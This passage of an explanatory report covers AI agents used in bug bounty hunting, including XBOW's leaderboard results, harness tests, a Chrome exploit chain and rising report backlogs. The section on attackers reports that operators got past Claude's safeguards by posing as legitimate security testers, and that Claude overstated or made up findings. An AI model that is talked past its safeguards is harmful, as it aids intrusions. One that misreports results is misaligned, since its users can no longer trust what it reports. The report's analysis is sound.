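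XBOW's defense of the informative reports is weaker, because programs publish their policies in advance. Another commenter replied that XBOW was sending hundreds of reports that broke the rules and should work on that. Commenters usually answered that human hunters are worse. Some who had experience running bounty programs described a flood of nonsense, including threats to sue over unpaid "flaws". But they were comparing XBOW with the average sender, while Waisman wrote that XBOW had proved an AI can perform "at the highest level of security research". Judging that claim would require the share of duplicate and informative reports among the other leading researchers, which neither company published.

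A researcher's reputation can also affect whether a program accepts a report. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programs reject reports, found that researchers with high reputation get better outcomes than those with low reputation, even when their reports are nearly identical. If this held for XBOW, its early successes would have made later ones somewhat easier. The same effect would have helped the established human hunters near the top.

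### What XBOW earned

The critic who relayed the XSS figure also found that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024. That is a good sum for a hobbyist but well below what professional bug hunters make. XBOW had never claimed to lead in earnings.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 84,900 valid reports and $81 million in bounties for the year to June 2025. XBOW's 433 accepted reports equal about 0.5% of that report total, but the $40,000 it earned is only about 0.05% of the bounties. The periods don't match exactly, but that can't explain a tenfold gap. XBOW earned less than $100 per accepted report, while the average bounty on the platform was $1,090.

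The many unpaid VDP reports account for much of this gap, so low earnings don't mean the flaws were worthless. Payment can also be slow. De Moor said in the summer of 2025 that many payouts were still to come, and one hunter on Hacker News had waited three years for a bounty on a critical flaw.

But earnings do matter to whether XBOW could have replaced professional hunters, who have to live on their bounties. XBOW's bounties did not cover the cost of running the system, which de Moor called "quite compute intensive and not cheap", though he did not say how large the loss was. The economics then changed quickly. *we built a hackbot* (Thacker, 2026) reports that by December 2025 a skilled hacker could spend hundreds of dollars on language models to find flaws worth thousands.

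Ranking researchers by money has also become more common. Microsoft's leaderboard used points until June 2026 and now ranks people by the bounties they receive. Microsoft's *From points to payouts* (2026) argues that bounties are a clearer signal of a flaw's impact. The company could make this change because it had recently extended bounties to more of its products. On HackerOne, where many programs pay nothing, a ranking by money would leave out real flaws in the systems of hospitals, charities or governments that run only a VDP.

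### A company among individuals

Many hunters objected to the contest itself. XBOW had a staff and millions of dollars from investors, while most of its rivals were individuals. Its software could also test thousands of sites at once, which is a large advantage on a leaderboard based on total points, regardless of hours or costs. XBOW did have one handicap as a newcomer, since by its own account it had no undecided reports from earlier quarters that could still earn points.

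After complaints, HackerOne split the leaderboard in the summer of 2025 into individuals and "collectives", the group that now includes XBOW. Prins told CyberScoop that the deciding difference was that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding behind it, not that it used AI, since many hackers do. Someone who runs a hackbot alone can still appear on the individual board, so it is not a ranking of unaided humans.

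The same critic observed in early 2026 that much the same freelancers still led bug bounty rankings as before XBOW's announcement, although language models had improved a great deal since. Many of these freelancers used AI, but the critic's impression was that they still did most of the difficult work themselves. This counts against predictions in 2025 that companies with AI agents would soon take over bug bounty hunting. It is weaker evidence about what the agents could do, because XBOW had stopped competing for rank in August and HackerOne had moved companies to a separate leaderboard.

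## Do AI bug hunters help attackers or defenders more?

AI bug hunters favor defenders when an organization tests its own software before release and fixes what it finds. For software already in use, they probably favor attackers at present, because organizations fix flaws much more slowly than researchers now find them. The offense-defense balance, meaning whether a change in technology makes attacking or defending relatively easier and cheaper, depends partly on how good the tools are, and they have improved greatly since XBOW led the leaderboard in June 2025.

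### GPT-5 in XBOW's harness

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its own tests found only modest hacking ability. The model did about as well as its predecessor o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. On August 15, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported much stronger results with GPT-5 in XBOW's harness. GPT-5 solved 79% of XBOW's internal challenges, compared with 55% for the company's best mix of older models in the same harness. When XBOW repeated a demonstration on live HackerOne targets, the new agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.

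Neither figure quite supports XBOW's claim of gains "of more than a factor of two", but a third comparison does. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the flaws the old agent had found, while the old agent found 23% of those the GPT-5 agent found. If both percentages describe the same overlap, the GPT-5 agent found about three times as many flaws. Its findings were also more reliable in some categories. For flaws that expose files, false positives fell from 18% to none, although the XSS validator sometimes accepted false findings from GPT-5.

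XBOW sells a harness, so it has an interest in showing that harnesses matter. It did not run GPT-5 on the same targets without one, so the results don't show how much the harness contributed. The results do show that two models with similar scores in one set-up can differ greatly in another. XBOW had gained little from o3. De Moor and Ziegler suggest that GPT-5 did better because it could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a site and prepared the next step of an attack. An older reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, once spent many minutes reasoning before it sent the site a single request, then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong.

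A developer who tests a model without a good harness therefore learns only the minimum that the model can do. OpenAI had acknowledged that its results "likely represent lower bounds". Outsiders do not need XBOW's software to get more out of a model. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5 solved two thirds of XBOW's original 104 challenges in an ordinary coding agent.

### A hackbot built by two people

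Joseph Thacker and a fellow bug hunter known as JD, a full-time cardiologist, built their own hackbot in 2026. In Thacker's post about it, JD describes a system that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, around the clock on a list of bug bounty targets. At first it stopped working on each target after about 20 minutes. Making it more persistent wasted money on sites with little to attack, so they added an agent to decide when to move on.

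About 80% of its findings were false positives. The hunters then added another agent solely to disprove findings, and the rate fell to about 60%. That means 1.5 false findings for every real one instead of 4, assuming the new agent did not also reject real flaws. The rate is still poor compared with that of XBOW's validators, which use ordinary code.

The bot's 126 findings in the first half of 2026 included 49 rated critical and 39 rated high. Together, these made up 70% of the total, compared with a third of XBOW's severity ratings in 2025. But some of the critical findings were new reports that no program had yet confirmed. Programs had accepted or were still reviewing 77 findings, closed 35 as duplicates, and closed 14 as informative or not applicable. Thacker counts the 77 and the duplicates, 89% of the total, as confirmed real, but reports still in review are not confirmed. More than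 half of the bot's raw findings were false, so someone must have removed most of the false ones before they reached a program.

Many of the flaws let one user read or change another user's data. XBOW's validators had handled these flaws badly in 2025, and an agent can rarely find them without logging in. At one point the hackbot used 80% of its tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, trying to log in to sites. The hunters gave that job to a separate agent on an ordinary computer. JD says this improved the quality of the findings more than any model upgrade did, although a new version of Claude had made the project possible.

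### The Chrome exploit chain

Google's Chrome browser is a much harder target than most websites. It runs a web page's code inside two nested sandboxes, which keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. To escape both, an attacker needs an exploit chain, which uses several flaws one after another. XBOW built one from three previously unknown flaws between August 2 and August 7, 2026. Opening a web page was enough for the chain to run an attacker's code on a user's Windows computer. Google fixed the flaws and paid $250,000, its first reward for a full Chrome chain under rules introduced that April.

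The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, explains that XBOW didn't ask one agent for a complete attack. It ran parallel searches with narrower goals, such as getting past one of the sandboxes. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the exploits. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the results and decided which parts to join. They also prepared spare parts. This saved one version of the chain when a flaw in it turned out to be one Google already knew about, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). (The Hacker News is a security news site, unrelated to the forum Hacker News.)

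The six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. XBOW put the AI charges for the six days at roughly $40,000, which excludes salaries and what it had learned from the first chain. The speed seems to have been unusual even in 2026. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes another AI-assisted attack on Chrome, with five flaws, that took three months of part-time work and earned $117,000.

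Models have also improved at attacking whole networks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

### What defenders gain

A defender can search for flaws before release, as XBOW's customers do. The software's owner can also give an agent the source code, accounts with different privileges, and canaries in the right places, which makes the search cheaper and the results more certain. Once the owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it.

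Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Anyone can read open-source code, including the Chrome code XBOW's agents searched. Attackers can often sign up for an account like any other customer. And most software is already in use, so its owners can no longer test it before attackers do.

Bug bounties help defenders by paying outsiders to disclose flaws instead of using or selling them. XBOW lost money on bounties in 2025, but its Chrome reward was six times the AI bill for the final chain. Over a quarter of the hackbot's reports concerned flaws that a program already knew about, usually because someone else had found them first. This suggests that attackers would often have found the same flaws anyway, which makes disclosure more valuable.

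### What attackers gain

An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also ignore the rules that disqualified so many of XBOW's reports, so they can use flaws in excluded systems that would earn a bounty hunter nothing. False positives matter less to attackers too, since they have no reputation to lose and can try each finding, though failed attempts may give them away.

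Above all, attackers don't have to wait for anyone to triage or fix a bug. Google released fixes for two of the Chrome flaws on August 25 and September 3, which was 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished its exploit chain. Another group with the same chain could have used it throughout that time, and for longer against anyone who hadn't restarted the browser. Most vendors are also slower than Google and have less money.

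Most organizations seem to be falling behind on fixing flaws. In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, HackerOne executives Aggarwal and Singh analyzed the company's data for the year to March 2026. HackerOne sells help with checking and fixing flaws. Aggarwal and Singh report that submissions rose by about 76% while the number of flaws fixed each month fell by about 46%. The backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew more than 21-fold, and the backlog of critical ones about 25-fold. The share of critical flaws that organizations resolved fell from over 83% to under 40%.

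The backlog figures may exaggerate the change. If the count covers only reports from that year, it would have grown about twelvefold between the first month and the twelfth even if it rose by the same amount each month. Recent reports have also had less time to be resolved, which lowers the resolution rate. Aggarwal and Singh give no starting number and don't explain how they allowed for this. The fall in monthly fixes is better evidence. With 1.76 times as many reports and 0.54 times as many fixes, organizations were fixing about 70% fewer flaws per report.

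At the same time, the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 80%. But that average covers only flaws that organizations fixed, so it can fall just because they fix the easy ones right away and leave the rest.

Reporting a flaw also takes work after it is found, and in 2025 XBOW had a backlog of unreported Docker Hub flaws. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that "defense is behind". She blamed the many handoffs between finding a flaw and fixing it, each of which creates a queue. She thinks AI can propose fixes for new software but can't yet safely untangle old and complex systems without expert supervision.

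A growing backlog gives attackers opportunities, but they don't necessarily take them. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026), from another security vendor, counts 8,539 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. Perhaps attackers already had all the flaws they could use, or lacked something else, such as people to carry out attacks. The count of exploited flaws includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, so it would miss a successful attack that used an unknown flaw.

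### How AI reports changed bug bounty programs

Submissions on HackerOne kept rising, and by June 2026 HackerOne put the increase over a year at 92%. Sprague told McKinsey that these were not just "AI slop", since the share of valid reports had held steady. GitHub complained of a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. They can both be right, because when submissions rise and the valid share stays the same, the number of invalid reports rises too. HackerOne said in April that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable. At that rate, if a program's submissions rose 76%, from 100 to 176, it would have 44 real flaws to fix instead of 25, and 132 other reports to read instead of 75.

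GitHub restructured its program in response. From July 27, 2026, GitHub (2026) pays much more to an invited group of proven researchers than to the public:

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public rates are at most half of what GitHub paid before. A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can qualify for the invited group with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings.

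GitHub also introduced a minimum Signal score. Researchers below it can submit up to four reports to establish a record. Since Signal ignores duplicates and reports closed as "informative", the minimum would do little by itself against a hackbot that sends many of those. But GitHub had announced earlier in the year that it would close reports in its excluded categories as "not applicable", which lowers Signal. GitHub still welcomes AI tools if researchers check the results and show a working attack. It noted that some other programs had shut down entirely.

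These changes have not made bug bounties less lucrative overall. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague said that payouts to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026. Submissions rose much faster, so the average payout per report probably fell by around 30%, although the periods don't match exactly and many payments were still to come. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less and less. Google's changes fit this pattern. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that after cutting its Chrome rewards, Google quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws in October.

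Sprague argued that people are still better at finding flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that someone can abuse, because they understand what the business intended. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named these flaws as their fastest-growing category. That figure reflects where researchers are looking, so it is only weak evidence of what AI can't find. Thacker's hackbot had already found many access flaws, and finding those also depends on knowing who should be allowed to do what. Sprague declined to predict how long the human advantage would last.

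Lower rewards for routine flaws make sense if bug bounty programs use AI to find those flaws themselves. If the programs don't, fewer people will report the flaws, which will remain just as useful to criminals.

### How attackers have used AI

The best-documented early case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. To get past the model's safeguards, the operators pretended to work for security firms carrying out legitimate tests.

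People and AI divided the work much as they do with a hackbot. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs, joined by a custom harness. The attackers also had the hackbot builders' main problem, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

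A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described criminals, a lone political activist and other spies working the same way. One small group, including two Chinese undergraduates, had agents search network equipment for unknown flaws and obtained more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, an intruder got into a software provider through an XSS flaw, the type critics considered too easy when XBOW reported it, and eventually took data from thousands of its customers' organizations.

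But many of the intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys, so the attackers didn't need a new flaw. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, including the search through stolen data. Better bug hunting by defenders would do little to counter most of those stages.

### What bug bounty data cannot show

Bug bounty platforms record only the flaws that people choose to report. A 76% rise in submissions therefore doesn't show how much more attackers are searching, if at all. A report also doesn't show whether someone had already used the flaw. Organizations with bounty programs are a select group, since they have at least set up a way to receive reports.

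Someone who reports a bug may also be an attacker. Anthropic found that one extortionist had broken into two companies and claimed to have collected HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. The extortionist also appeared to search HackerOne reports for information about targets.

Evidence on criminals has to come from other sources, which also have gaps. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it can see only the misuse that it detects on its own models. It can't see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. According to AISI, open-weight models lagged behind the best models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026.
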